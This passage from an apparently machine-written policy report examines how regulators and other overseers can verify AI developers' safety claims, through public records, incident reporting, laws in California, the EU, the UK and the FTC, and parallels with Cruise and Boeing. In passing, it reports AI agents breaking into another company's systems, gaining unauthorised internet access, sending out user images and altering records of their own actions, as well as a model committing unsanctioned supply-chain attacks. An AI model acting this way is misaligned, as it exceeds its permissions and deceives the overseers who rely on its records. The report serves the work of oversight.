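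| Incident databases | Volunteers and editors, mostly from press reports | Completeness and safeguard claims | None in practice |
| Procurement records | Government buyers and their suppliers | Procedure claims, such as which safeguards a supplier promised | Up to three times the government's loss for knowingly false claims for payment |
| Whistleblowers | Current or former staff | Internal, procedure and completeness claims | Prosecution for lying under oath or to federal investigators |
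| Affected companies | Organisations that an AI system harmed | Completeness and safeguard claims | Depends on the company, since a listed one can face fines for misleading investors |

Penalties make people less likely to say something false. In the earlier worked example, the developer's statement had a likelihood ratio of only 1.58, because the developer would vouch for a broken safeguard 60% of the time. If fear of prosecution cut that to 20%, the ratio would be 4.75, and the statement would raise the overseer's confidence from 0.70 to 0.92 instead of 0.79. But a penalty can't deter a mistake that nobody at the company has noticed. At best, it makes the company check more carefully before anyone signs.

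Penalties also change what companies choose to say. In a share prospectus such as Anthropic's, lawyers tend to list every danger they can think of, because investors can sue over a risk the company left out. A general warning is therefore weak evidence that the company expects trouble, while a specific statement about something that has already happened is more useful as evidence.

Court filings vary widely in their strength as evidence. A complaint, like California's against OpenAI, contains one side's allegations, and the lawyers need only a reasonable basis for them. The statement of facts that Volkswagen accepted when it pleaded guilty is much stronger evidence, because the company had good reason to dispute anything untrue in it.

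Archived copies are useful when a dispute depends on wording. For example, whether OpenAI had to publish a risk tier for GPT-6 Astra depends partly on the phrase "where appropriate and practicable" in its governance framework. An overseer judging the September release needs the text that was in force that month, and OpenAI can't edit a copy in an outside archive. A developer's own change log is weaker evidence because the developer chooses which changes to list.

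### xAI's gas turbines in Memphis

The best-documented check of an AI company against public records concerns air pollution. It shows how the method works but is not evidence about any model's safety.

In June 2024 xAI, the maker of Grok, began operating a data centre in south Memphis, Tennessee, and brought in portable gas turbines to help power it. The Guardian's *Elon Musk’s xAI accused of pollution over Memphis supercomputer* (2025) describes what happened the following April:

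1. The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), a nonprofit legal group, announced that at least 35 turbines were on the site without air permits. xAI had applied to the county health department for permission to run 15.
2. Days later the mayor, Paul Young, who supported the project, said: "There are 35, but there are only 15 that are on." The others, he said, were in storage.
3. SELC obtained thermal images from a flight over the site. They showed 33 turbines giving off significant heat.
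4. The newspaper asked xAI, the mayor and the health department for comment. None of them replied.

An overseer should probably have counted both apparent sources for the figure of 15 running turbines as claims from the company. Mayor Young gave the figure after talking to the xAI team, according to the local television station WREG. An anonymous group also mailed fliers about "those 15 xAI turbines" to thousands of residents, but few people outside the company could have known how many turbines were on.

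The images were strong evidence against the claim that turbines were in storage, because a stored turbine isn't hot. They weren't quite conclusive, since xAI could have started another 18 turbines between the mayor's statement and the flight, and a turbine stays warm for a while after it is switched off. But neither explanation fits well with turbines being in storage. SELC opposed the project and might have picked a busy moment for the flight, but xAI could have responded with its fuel records.

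The two sides agreed that 35 turbines were on the site but disagreed about whether the law required xAI to have permits for them, which no photograph could show. The defence, from a webinar that Willison (2025) quotes, was that temporary sources can stay for up to 364 days a year without a permit.

### What happened afterwards

On 1 May 2025 xAI connected the site to a new electricity substation. The Greater Memphis Chamber, a business association, announced in *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025) that the temporary turbines were being removed, although about half of those operating would stay until a second substation was ready. The Chamber gave no numbers.

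The health department granted the permit for 15 turbines on 2 July. The Southern Environmental Law Center's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025) cites a satellite image from 1 July that shows at least 24 on the site. Unlike the thermal images, this one doesn't show whether the turbines were running.

SELC appealed on behalf of a local group and the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. On 15 December the county's Air Pollution Control Board dismissed the appeal by six votes to one, according to the Tri-State Defender. The Memphis Flyer reports that the health department's lawyers had told the board the EPA considered permits unnecessary for temporary turbines. xAI's lawyers argued that air quality had improved since the turbines arrived. In its reply to the appeal, quoted by WREG, the company said that all the temporary turbines had gone and only permitted ones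 were running.

So the campaigners were right about the number of turbines but lost the appeal. According to a Senate Environment and Public Works Committee page from April 2026, xAI removed the unpermitted turbines only after it had its permit.

By then, a similar dispute was under way just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where xAI had installed turbines for a second data centre. Journalists flew a drone with a thermal camera over that site too, for Floodlight's *A different set of rules*. The most revealing evidence, however, was a set of emails from xAI's consultants to the state regulator, which Reuters obtained through a public records request. The Next Web's *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* reports that the emails put the number of turbines at 59, and that the company had acknowledged 27 in January 2026.

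The consultants' count is good evidence of how many turbines there were, because they were writing to a regulator rather than the public and had no obvious reason to exaggerate. It doesn't prove that the January figure was false, because Reuters published the emails in July and xAI may have added turbines in the meantime. Reuters also calculated that 30 of the turbines could emit close to 2,500 short tons of nitrogen oxides a year, compared with a threshold of 100 for federal permits. The emissions estimate is less certain than the count because it relies on manufacturers' specifications and assumes that the turbines run continuously at 80% of capacity.

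In January, EPA (2026) issued a rule that a turbine staying for more than 24 months doesn't count as temporary for any part of that time. According to The Next Web, the agency also said that temporary turbines above the emissions thresholds need permits. That seems to conflict with what the health department's lawyers had told the Memphis board a month earlier.

The NAACP sued xAI over its Southaven turbines in April, and on 30 October a federal judge refused to dismiss the case (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). Mississippi's regulator had told xAI in July 2025 that the turbines were exempt, partly because each one sat on a trailer. The judge ruled that the regulator's view didn't bind the court and that the plant is not a "mobile source". The NAACP is asking for up to $124,426 a day for each violation, but the court has not decided whether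 xAI owes anything.

When the Justice Department intervened in the lawsuit on xAI's side in June, it argued that curbing the turbines could threaten national security because Grok supports American military operations, including in Iran. An overseer reading only xAI's safety documents might not have learned about this military use.

For AI safety, images and permits are most useful for checking claims about data centres. A site's power supply limits how much computing a company can do there. The Southaven turbines in the NAACP's complaint, for example, can generate at least 495 megawatts. An overseer could use such figures to check a developer's statement about the scale of its operations, but the figures would not show which model the developer was training or what that model could do.

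### How recent AI incidents became public

An overseer can't observe a model's misbehaviour from a distance, so it depends on someone noticing and reporting it. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, concludes that the public learned of recent incidents only through independent research and through disclosures by AI developers, government evaluators and the companies that AI agents had broken into. The incidents involving Hugging Face, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute all became public in one of these ways. Several jurisdictions already require incident reports, and GovAI takes this pattern as a sign that those rules have important gaps.

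A company that suffers an attack is a valuable witness because it has its own logs and doesn't need the developer's permission to publish. But it may not know whose AI was responsible. Arnold and Llerena (2026) report in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that OpenAI identified its models as responsible five days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach. Until then, the public knew that an AI agent had attacked the company but not who had built the agent. GovAI therefore wants more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions to its developer.

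The victim may also notice nothing, like the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July. Some victims prefer to stay anonymous, as those in Anthropic's incidents did, so an overseer cannot question them.

California's reporting rules did not cover the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share the lessons with one another. GovAI recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also wants the rules to specify which data developers must keep. This would help later investigators, who can't compare a developer's account with deleted logs.

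*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) describes reporting systems that also take information from users, victims and anyone else who knows of an incident. The AI Incident Database, a public collection begun in 2018, comes close to this, since anyone can submit a report. Its founder compares it with aviation's accident archives and argues that without a collective memory, companies repeat one another's mistakes. But the database covers harm that has already happened, mostly from products in public use, and leaves out near misses. Many entries are copies of press articles, such as the Guardian's story about the Memphis turbines, so anyone who cited both the entry and the article would be citing one source twice.

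### Whistleblowers

Staff can report things that leave no trace outside the company. For example, an engineer who runs a monitoring system may know that it was off for a month, which an overseer has few other ways to find out. But the engineer may not know whether the company's leaders knew, so investigators begin by separating what a witness saw from what the witness heard or inferred.

Investigators then look for records that the witness did not create, like the travel records that contradicted Curveball. For an AI company, the equivalent might be an access log showing whether the witness could open the relevant file. Investigators can also interview colleagues separately and ask for details that somebody inventing the story would be unlikely to get right, such as the date of a meeting or the name of a configuration file. If the company's records match those details, that is strong evidence,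 provided the witness could not have seen the records while preparing the account.

A witness may stand to gain money, as Ranbaxy's whistleblower did, or may have a grievance or work for a competitor. Any of these motives gives an investigator reason to rely less on the witness's word and more on documents the witness can point to, though it doesn't make the account false. An accusation is somewhat more credible when it comes from an employee who owns shares in the company, because that employee loses money by damaging it.

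Many people with relevant knowledge never come forward. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. California's AI law now protects some employees from retaliation, mainly those whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks. A contractor who rates a model's answers could easily notice a missing filter but have no such protection.

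### How much there is to compare

Records can contradict a developer only if the developer has said something specific. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on how much they disclose, using 100 indicators. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), reports an average score of 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney both scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used for training, and how people use the models after release.

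The fall partly reflects changes in the Index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team made several indicators stricter and scored four of the 13 companies, including xAI and Midjourney, for the first time. The edition also covers models that are now old, including OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 and Grok 3.

A high score means that a company has published a lot, not that what it published is true. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies, including IBM and OpenAI, submitted reports on their own models, and the Index team wrote the reports on the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. An overseer would have many statements to check for IBM, which scored 95, but few for xAI, which scored 14, however good the outside records are.

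Public material may shrink further. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which assesses 13 organisations, warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly direct information to private channels. Regulators might learn more as a result, but journalists, researchers and insurers would have less public information to compare.

### What the records leave out

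Public records are much better at establishing that a legal event took place than at showing how a model behaves. In October 2025, OpenAI signed a public memorandum with California's attorney general that gave its nonprofit foundation a year to appoint another director from outside the for-profit company's board. The campaign site *OpenAI Report Card* confirms that OpenAI met this condition about six weeks early by appointing Paul Christiano in September 2026, which anyone can verify. The site also judges that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". No public record can settle whether the new director makes OpenAI's models any safer.

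Counting press reports overstates the independent evidence, because some only summarise a system card and so repeat the developer's account, even if they add a critic's comment. Journalists produce new evidence when they interview a witness or request documents, as Reuters did in Mississippi.

A lack of outside reports is easy to misread, because its value as evidence depends on how likely outsiders were to notice and report an incident. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 50% chance that a serious incident has happened. If outsiders would have noticed and reported it 90% of the time, hearing nothing lowers that chance to about 9%. If they would have done so only 5% of the time, the chance falls only to about 49%. Attacks on large technology companies may be closer to the first case, but failures inside a developer's own systems are usually closer to the second. For example, no outsider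 reported the missing filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms.

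## What does the law let overseers demand and verify?

Nobody outside Anthropic noticed that its biological-weapon filters were off for contractors, but a regulator entitled to ask where the company runs its models, and with which filters, might have. Whether a regulator can ask depends on the law. An overseer might have any of four legal powers:

- to require a safety document
- to punish a developer whose document is false
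- to obtain the evidence behind the document, such as logs and full test results
- to test the model itself

California can require documents and punish false ones. The European Union can do both, and can also demand evidence and test models. Britain has no law on frontier AI that gives it any of these powers, although developers voluntarily let AISI test many models.

### California and the states that followed

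California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies most of its duties to developers that train very large models and have revenue above $500 million. These developers must "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework, according to the bill's digest on CalMatters. Because they must implement the framework, they can break the law by ignoring their own rules, which is what the Midas Project accuses OpenAI of doing with its risk tiers. But developers also write those rules, and can make them vague enough that they are hard to break.

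With each new model, the developer must publish a report that states, among other things, the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The developer doesn't have to use outside evaluators.

Stanford Law School's (2025) outline of the bill lists a prohibition on false statements alongside these duties. In the final law, the prohibition covers materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether the company follows its framework. It exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. For example, Anthropic seems to have believed the "very low" rating in its February risk report, so a dispute over the exemption would probably be about whether it was reasonable to overlook platforms that about 50,000 people could use.

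Only the attorney general can sue, for at most $1 million per violation. That is little for companies of this size. Anthropic, for example, expects to spend at least $1 billion on outside evaluation over five years.

The state gets much less of the underlying evidence. Large developers send its Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and must keep unredacted copies of what they publish. The attorney general would usually have to open an investigation or go to court to see the logs behind a summary. SB 53 doesn't give any official the power to test a model.

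Employees can fill some of this gap by reporting safety violations. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill describes stronger protection for those who do. Covered employees can go to the attorney general, who could then have a reason to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and tell anyone who uses it what they are doing about the report.

In the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, Scott Singer and colleagues expect California to need more capacity for evaluating models and more information about serious incidents. They write that the state's SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in places including New York and Illinois. New York's governor signed its version, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. According to her announcement, developers will have 72 hours to report an incident and can face a penalty of up to $3 million for a repeated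 violation.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission all four powers over general-purpose models. The Commission has been able to enforce them through its AI Office since 2 August 2026:

- Under Article 91 it can demand documents and information from a developer.
- Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents are not enough or if it is investigating a serious risk. It can ask for access to the source code as well as the normal interface.
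- Under Article 93 it can ask the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model.

A developer that gives the regulator misleading information or refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It therefore has a strong reason to be more careful in its answers to the regulator than in a blog post.

Most developers show that they comply by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that sets out how to meet the Act's obligations. Signatories give the AI Office their safety frameworks and a report on each model. Martino Lena objects that the Code specifies when during development a company must disclose information, but lets the company decide what is relevant and how to describe it. A company can therefore comply while disclosing little.

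Her example is the GPT-6 Astra system card, in which OpenAI reported that monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable. OpenAI released the model anyway, relying mainly on its alignment. The AI Office could demand the monitoring data under Article 91, but the data would not show how much loss of monitoring is acceptable. Martino Lena proposes that the Office keep a public list of the points where developers make such judgements and require them to explain each one. This would let the Office compare companies, although it would still need to check the explanations.

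It is not publicly clear whether the AI Office has used any of these powers yet. Martino Lena, writing three months after enforcement began, describes the powers but gives no case of the Office using them. The Office could have requested documents without announcing it, so the lack of a reported case is only weak evidence that it hasn't acted. For now, the powers give developers a reason to be careful, but they have produced no published result that anyone could use to check a safety document.

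### The United Kingdom

Britain is in roughly the opposite position. AISI has published some of the best outside tests of advanced models, but it relies on developers to give it access voluntarily. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes how quickly it can lose that access. In September the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days.

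*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report published on 18 November by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the country's arrangements. Two of them are the lack of legal powers to get access to models and the lack of independent verification of safety claims. The committee is right to list these separately, because access to a model doesn't let AISI confirm that a company ran the tests it reported.

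The committee also points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action "when public and company safety assessments differ". For instance, no British law obliged OpenAI to respond when AISI found that GPT-6 Astra made more unsanctioned supply-chain attacks than earlier OpenAI models. The committee's proposals include a legal duty on developers to prevent harm.

The government normally takes about two months to reply formally to such a report, but ministers have already taken positions on its main ideas. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, set out four principles for international talks (transcript in Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). One is independent verification by experts, possibly working inside the companies, who can check whether developers manage risks effectively. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, then raised Anthropic's recent redaction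 of an evaluator's evidence and asked whether the companies would cooperate. Burnham replied that the principles drew on conversations with them, including Anthropic.

A week later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent tests. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), he argued that most frontier development happens in the United States and China, and that a British rule could make the country lose access to technology it needs, including for defence. The day before, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service, Blaise Metreweli, had called for developers to give independent researchers access before release.

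The government thus supports independent verification as an international standard but not, for now, as a British legal requirement. Reynolds has a point about leverage, because Parliament could ban the sale of untested models in Britain but would struggle to make an American company hand over a model it doesn't sell there. Waiting to legislate also has risks. During the 17 days in September, a foreign government was able to interrupt AISI's work with a request.

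### When a safety claim becomes a deceptive statement

No US federal law requires safety documents, but a company that misleads its customers can break ordinary consumer law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces that law, confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The day before, technology leaders had signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). The investigation had begun in the summer, before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

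On 14 October the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that each is more than 50 pages long and requests marketing materials as well as documents about security incidents and safeguards. With both, investigators can compare what a company told customers with what its staff knew at the time.

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive and unfair practices. Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence*, a consultant's analysis, explains the tests for each. Suppose a developer's sales page states that its agents run in isolated environments. To show deception, the FTC would have to establish three things:

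1. The company made a claim, or left something out, that was likely to mislead customers.
2. Customers who took it that way were acting reasonably. They might read "isolated" as a fact about the product, but "safe for everyone" as advertising talk.
3. The claim was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what customers decided.

Under the FTC's standard, a claim can be deceptive even if the company didn't intend to mislead anyone. The company must also have had a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it, so a claim can be deceptive even if it later turns out to be true. That rule would be useful to an overseer in cases like Anthropic's February report. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of automated research was very low, but found that the report did not adequately support this. Under California's ban, Anthropic could answer that the statement was true, but if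 the FTC's rule applied, it would have to show what evidence it had in February.

It is uncertain whether the rule would apply to that document. A risk report is written mainly for specialists, and Anthropic could argue that no customer relied on it and that "very low" is an opinion. The FTC would have an easier case if Anthropic had repeated the rating in its marketing. Brinsa similarly argues that when Anthropic incorrectly told its models they had no internet access, the instruction was not advertising, but that the same statement to a business customer might be.

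To prove that a practice is unfair, the FTC must show that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. General worry about advanced AI would not qualify. A more promising basis for a claim is the incident OpenAI disclosed on 25 September, in which its agents sent data to outside websites, including 53 images that ChatGPT users had uploaded.

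The FTC has not said which of OpenAI's and Anthropic's statements it is examining, and its investigation is not a finding of wrongdoing. The agency also plans to ask METR for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026). METR's files could be very informative, but developers may share less with outside evaluators if they expect a regulator to read the evaluators' notes.

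The table compares the four powers. In each row, "no" means that no law specific to AI or consumers gives the overseer that power.

| Overseer | Require a document | Punish a false one | Obtain the evidence | Test the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Yes, a framework and a report on each new model | Up to $1 million per violation, with a good-faith exemption | Summaries, and more through an investigation or lawsuit | No |
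| European Commission | Yes, mainly for the AI Office | Fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Yes, under Article 91 | Yes, under Article 92 |
| United Kingdom | No | Only under general consumer law | No power specific to AI | Only if the developer agrees |
| Federal Trade Commission | No | Yes, if it misleads consumers | Yes, by civil investigative demand | No |

### What Hugging Face revealed about reporting thresholds

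An overseer can't demand evidence about an incident it has never heard of, so a great deal depends on which incidents developers must report. SB 53 calls these "critical safety incidents" and defines four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without authorisation, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
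- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Developers have 15 days to report such an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

According to GovAI, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's production systems, and California officials said this fell below the threshold. Nobody was hurt, which rules out most of the list. The provision on deception comes closer to applying, since some agents altered the records of their own actions and OpenAI had designed the tests to measure hacking, not deception. But the behavior would also have to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and the developer is the first to judge whether it did.

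OpenAI did notify the EU authorities. The Code of Practice gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, whether or not anyone was injured. So two overseers of the same company had different rights to be told about the same event. In Britain, the chair of another parliamentary committee asked ministers in September what reporting requirements applied to such incidents (House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026)). *Guardrails for growth* lists the absence of mandatory reporting as one of the ten gaps it identifies.

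The threshold matters most for warnings that come before any damage. GovAI wants developers to report near misses too. If California had such a rule with its present 15-day deadline, a report on the internet access that OpenAI's agents obtained on 26 May would have been due around 10 June, a month before the attack. Staff discovered the takeover of an internal service on 5 July, but a report on it would not have been due until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face cut the agents off. A rule on near misses would need a shorter deadline for failures of containment.

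More reporting could also overwhelm officials with trivial reports, and companies might look less hard for problems they would then have to report. To reduce that incentive, GovAI suggests piloting some legal protection for developers that report early and candidly. It also recommends independent investigations of serious incidents. In October, according to Curi, a White House task force announced an industry-wide mandate to report and fix incidents immediately, but Curi cites no statute for it.

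### Who should do the checking

Even an overseer with all four powers needs people who can use them, and the main proposals from 2026 assign this work differently. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* compares three of these proposals. Fathom advocates licensed private verifiers, so it is not neutral on the details. In the table, CAISI stands for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body.

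| Proposal | Who verifies | What CAISI would set | What could follow a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's governance blueprint | An auditor that the developer retains | The method of the audit | Advice from the government, which could not block a release |
| Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework | Qualified independent evaluators, supported by licensing and pooled funding | The safety outcomes | The government could block or deter a release |
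| Draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan | Private organisations that CAISI licenses | The safety outcomes | Attorneys general could seek a court order or penalties |

Anthropic wrote that "self-assessment is not enough". OpenAI's guidance on outside evaluation says that a model's abilities depend on the tools, memory and budget it is given, so a verifier has to test the whole system. That fits AISI's experience with Zero Energy, where a one-day limit would have hidden much of what GPT-6 Astra could do.

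Developers could hire auditors quickly and without a new law. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the six companies in the White House accord have agreed to do so by 31 December 2026. The pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for finishing the audits. The main objection is that developers would choose and pay their own auditors. Factories did this in Gujarat, and the auditors passed most of the readings that were over the limit. OpenAI could reply that a method set by CAISI would leave auditors less room for leniency, but Gujarat's auditors also had a prescribed method, and many apparently didn't follow it.

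Licensing would let the government remove a bad verifier. Connecticut authorised a voluntary pilot in May, and Virginia has ordered a study. But Gujarat's auditors also needed certificates, and the state's power to withdraw them did not make the auditors accurate. If developers can choose among licensed verifiers, the lenient ones may still get the work. Anthropic's framework includes safeguards against this, as well as pooled funding, which resembles the central payment in the Gujarat experiment. Fathom itself thinks a competitive market suits voluntary checks better than mandatory ones.

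A licensed verifier's approval could also give overseers more confidence than the tests justify. AISI wrote in 2024 that the science was too young for outside evaluations to certify a system as safe. Tests have improved greatly since then, but they are still much better at showing that a model is dangerous than at showing that it is safe.

Government testers don't depend on developers for business, and they can see classified information about threats, but their resources are limited. Metreweli put AISI's annual funding at £80 million and worldwide spending on AI at more than £2 trillion. A writer in Tech Policy Press who helped assemble an evaluation team recalls that it lacked the money and access to work inside the leading companies. Governments also have their own interests, as the White House's request to withhold models from AISI showed.

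A small government institute could check private verifiers by repeating a random sample of their tests, which may be a better use of its staff than testing everything. Checkers in the Gujarat experiment repeated only a random fifth of the auditors' readings. To do the same, the institute would need a legal right of access to the same models and records as the verifiers.

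## What does confirmation by another regulator add?

An overseer that can't test a model itself, like California, can ask one that can, like the European Commission. An overseer may therefore hear that a regulator elsewhere has "confirmed" a developer's claim. That could mean any of three things:

1. **Forwarding:** the other regulator passes on what the developer told it.
2. **Acceptance:** it relies on a decision that some other regulator made.
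3. **Checking:** it has examined the fact itself, by running a test, inspecting a site or reading original records.

Another regulator's confirmation corroborates a developer's claim only if that regulator has checked it. If the developer's file is wrong, a forwarded copy is wrong too, and a regulator that accepts another regulator's decision also accepts whatever the first one missed. A second check adds less if it is likely to share the first one's errors.

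Official statements don't always make clear which of the three has happened. In spring 2026, three governments commented on the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview. The Irish cyber agency had read Anthropic's published material, and its *National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) statement on Anthropic's Mythos Preview model* acknowledges that the model was unavailable for independent testing. *The implications of frontier AI models for cyber defence*, from New Zealand's NCSC, attributes the main claim to the company ("Anthropic says"). British ministers cited testing by AISI in their *Open Letter to Businesses on AI Cyber Threats* (Jarvis, 2026). The Irish and New Zealand agencies were open about what they relied on, but a journalist could still have written that three governments had confirmed Anthropic's claim, when only one of them pointed to a test of its own.

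### What Cruise told each agency

Forwarding can still reveal whether a company gave two regulators the same account. In October 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) discovered that Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, had given two regulators different accounts.

On the night of 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was still underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour.

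Cruise met the DMV the next day. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the company showed a video that ended when the car first stopped, and did not disclose that the car had moved again. The DMV learned of the second movement only by talking to another agency, which Bloomberg News identifies as the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. The DMV asked Cruise for the rest of the video and received it on 13 October.

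Cruise's staff remember the meeting differently. Their account is in a report by a law firm that Cruise and General Motors hired to investigate. Cruise (2024) filed the report with another state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). Staff said they had played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that included the dragging, but had trouble with the internet connection. They had planned to let "the video speak for itself" and wait for questions. The lawyers could not establish which video the DMV saw, and they interviewed no regulators, but they found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before that day's meetings and that nobody pointed it out to the DMV.

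| Agency | When it got or saw the full video | What Cruise told it about the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | 3 October | Nothing in written reports on 3 and 11 October, then disclosed it on 3 November |
| San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments | 3 October | Confirmed it when officials noticed and asked |
| DMV | 13 October | Nothing at the meeting on 3 October |
| CPUC | 19 October | Nothing on 3 October, and a written account on 19 October that mentioned the pullover but not the dragging |

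The dates of the written reports to NHTSA come from NHTSA's *Consent Order*. NHTSA had the full video within a day of the crash, but Cruise left the dragging out of two formal reports to the agency. A regulator checking with a counterpart therefore needs to compare both the records each received and the company's descriptions of what happened.

The penalties came from four directions:

- On 24 October 2023 the DMV suspended Cruise's permit for commercial driverless service, partly because the company had misrepresented safety information. A second order from California DMV (2023) suspended its permit for driverless testing.
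- In June 2024 Cruise agreed to pay the CPUC $112,500, as Claims Journal (2024) reports. That is $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which it withheld information. It had first offered $75,000.
- In September 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million.
- In November 2024 it accepted a $500,000 criminal fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors drop the case if the company behaves.

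According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise accepted responsibility in that agreement for giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. Ten months earlier, the law firm had concluded that the evidence did not establish any intent to mislead regulators. Its best argument was that Cruise was unlikely to hide from the DMV a video it had sent to NHTSA the same day. This is a reasonable point about the meetings, but it doesn't explain why the written reports left out the dragging.

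The DMV made the comparison that exposed the omission only because it happened to talk to the right people. Afterwards, the DMV would not consider restoring Cruise's permit until the company handed over everything it had given NHTSA for its investigation. An AI regulator could likewise ask a developer for a copy of whatever it has sent to other regulators about a model or an incident.

A difference between a company's accounts to two regulators doesn't prove deception, since agencies ask different questions and a company learns more over time. A match is even weaker evidence of honesty. Volkswagen gave federal and Californian regulators the same false account of its diesel cars for years, so comparing the two files would not have revealed the hidden software.

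### One approval of the Boeing 737 MAX, used around the world

The problem with the Boeing 737 MAX was that aviation authorities in other countries relied heavily on the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) approval when they issued their own. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. Under a long-standing arrangement, some of the people who did the certification work on the FAA's behalf were Boeing employees.

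The 737 MAX had new flight-control software, MCAS, that could push the nose down without any action by the pilots. Boeing first designed it for a rare high-speed manoeuvre and later extended it to low speeds, where it needed to move the tail much further. AVweb's *Review Panel* reports that Boeing made the system more aggressive without informing the FAA. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA's pilot-training group about the change.

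In October 2018 a 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia after MCAS reacted to a faulty sensor, and in March 2019 another crashed in Ethiopia. The two crashes killed 346 people. The Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, the OIG, found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also found that the delegation system did not ensure that the Boeing employees acting for the FAA were adequately independent.

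In 2018, the 737 Max had approvals from regulators on several continents. But for MCAS, those approvals depended largely on the same analysis by Boeing, because the foreign authorities had accepted the FAA's judgement and the FAA had accepted much of Boeing's. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* describes the affair as a blow to the FAA's "long-established primacy" among regulators.

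After the crashes, the FAA set up a team to review the original certification, drawn from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign authorities, including those of China, Indonesia and the European Union. The FAA members had not worked on that certification. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the team questioned FAA and Boeing staff and spent two weeks examining certification documents and data held by Boeing. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) reports that the team found the FAA knew too little about MCAS and was too little involved to assess Boeing's proposals properly. The team also found signs of "undue pressures" on Boeing's delegated staff.

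The team also concluded that the FAA had followed its process for modified aircraft, but the process considered changes one at a time and didn't require anyone to analyse how they all interacted. If a foreign regulator had asked in 2017 whether the FAA had followed its own rules, the answer would have been yes, and the aircraft would have been no safer. Similarly, an AI overseer who asks a counterpart only whether a developer followed its safety framework could get a true answer that doesn't show whether the framework is adequate.

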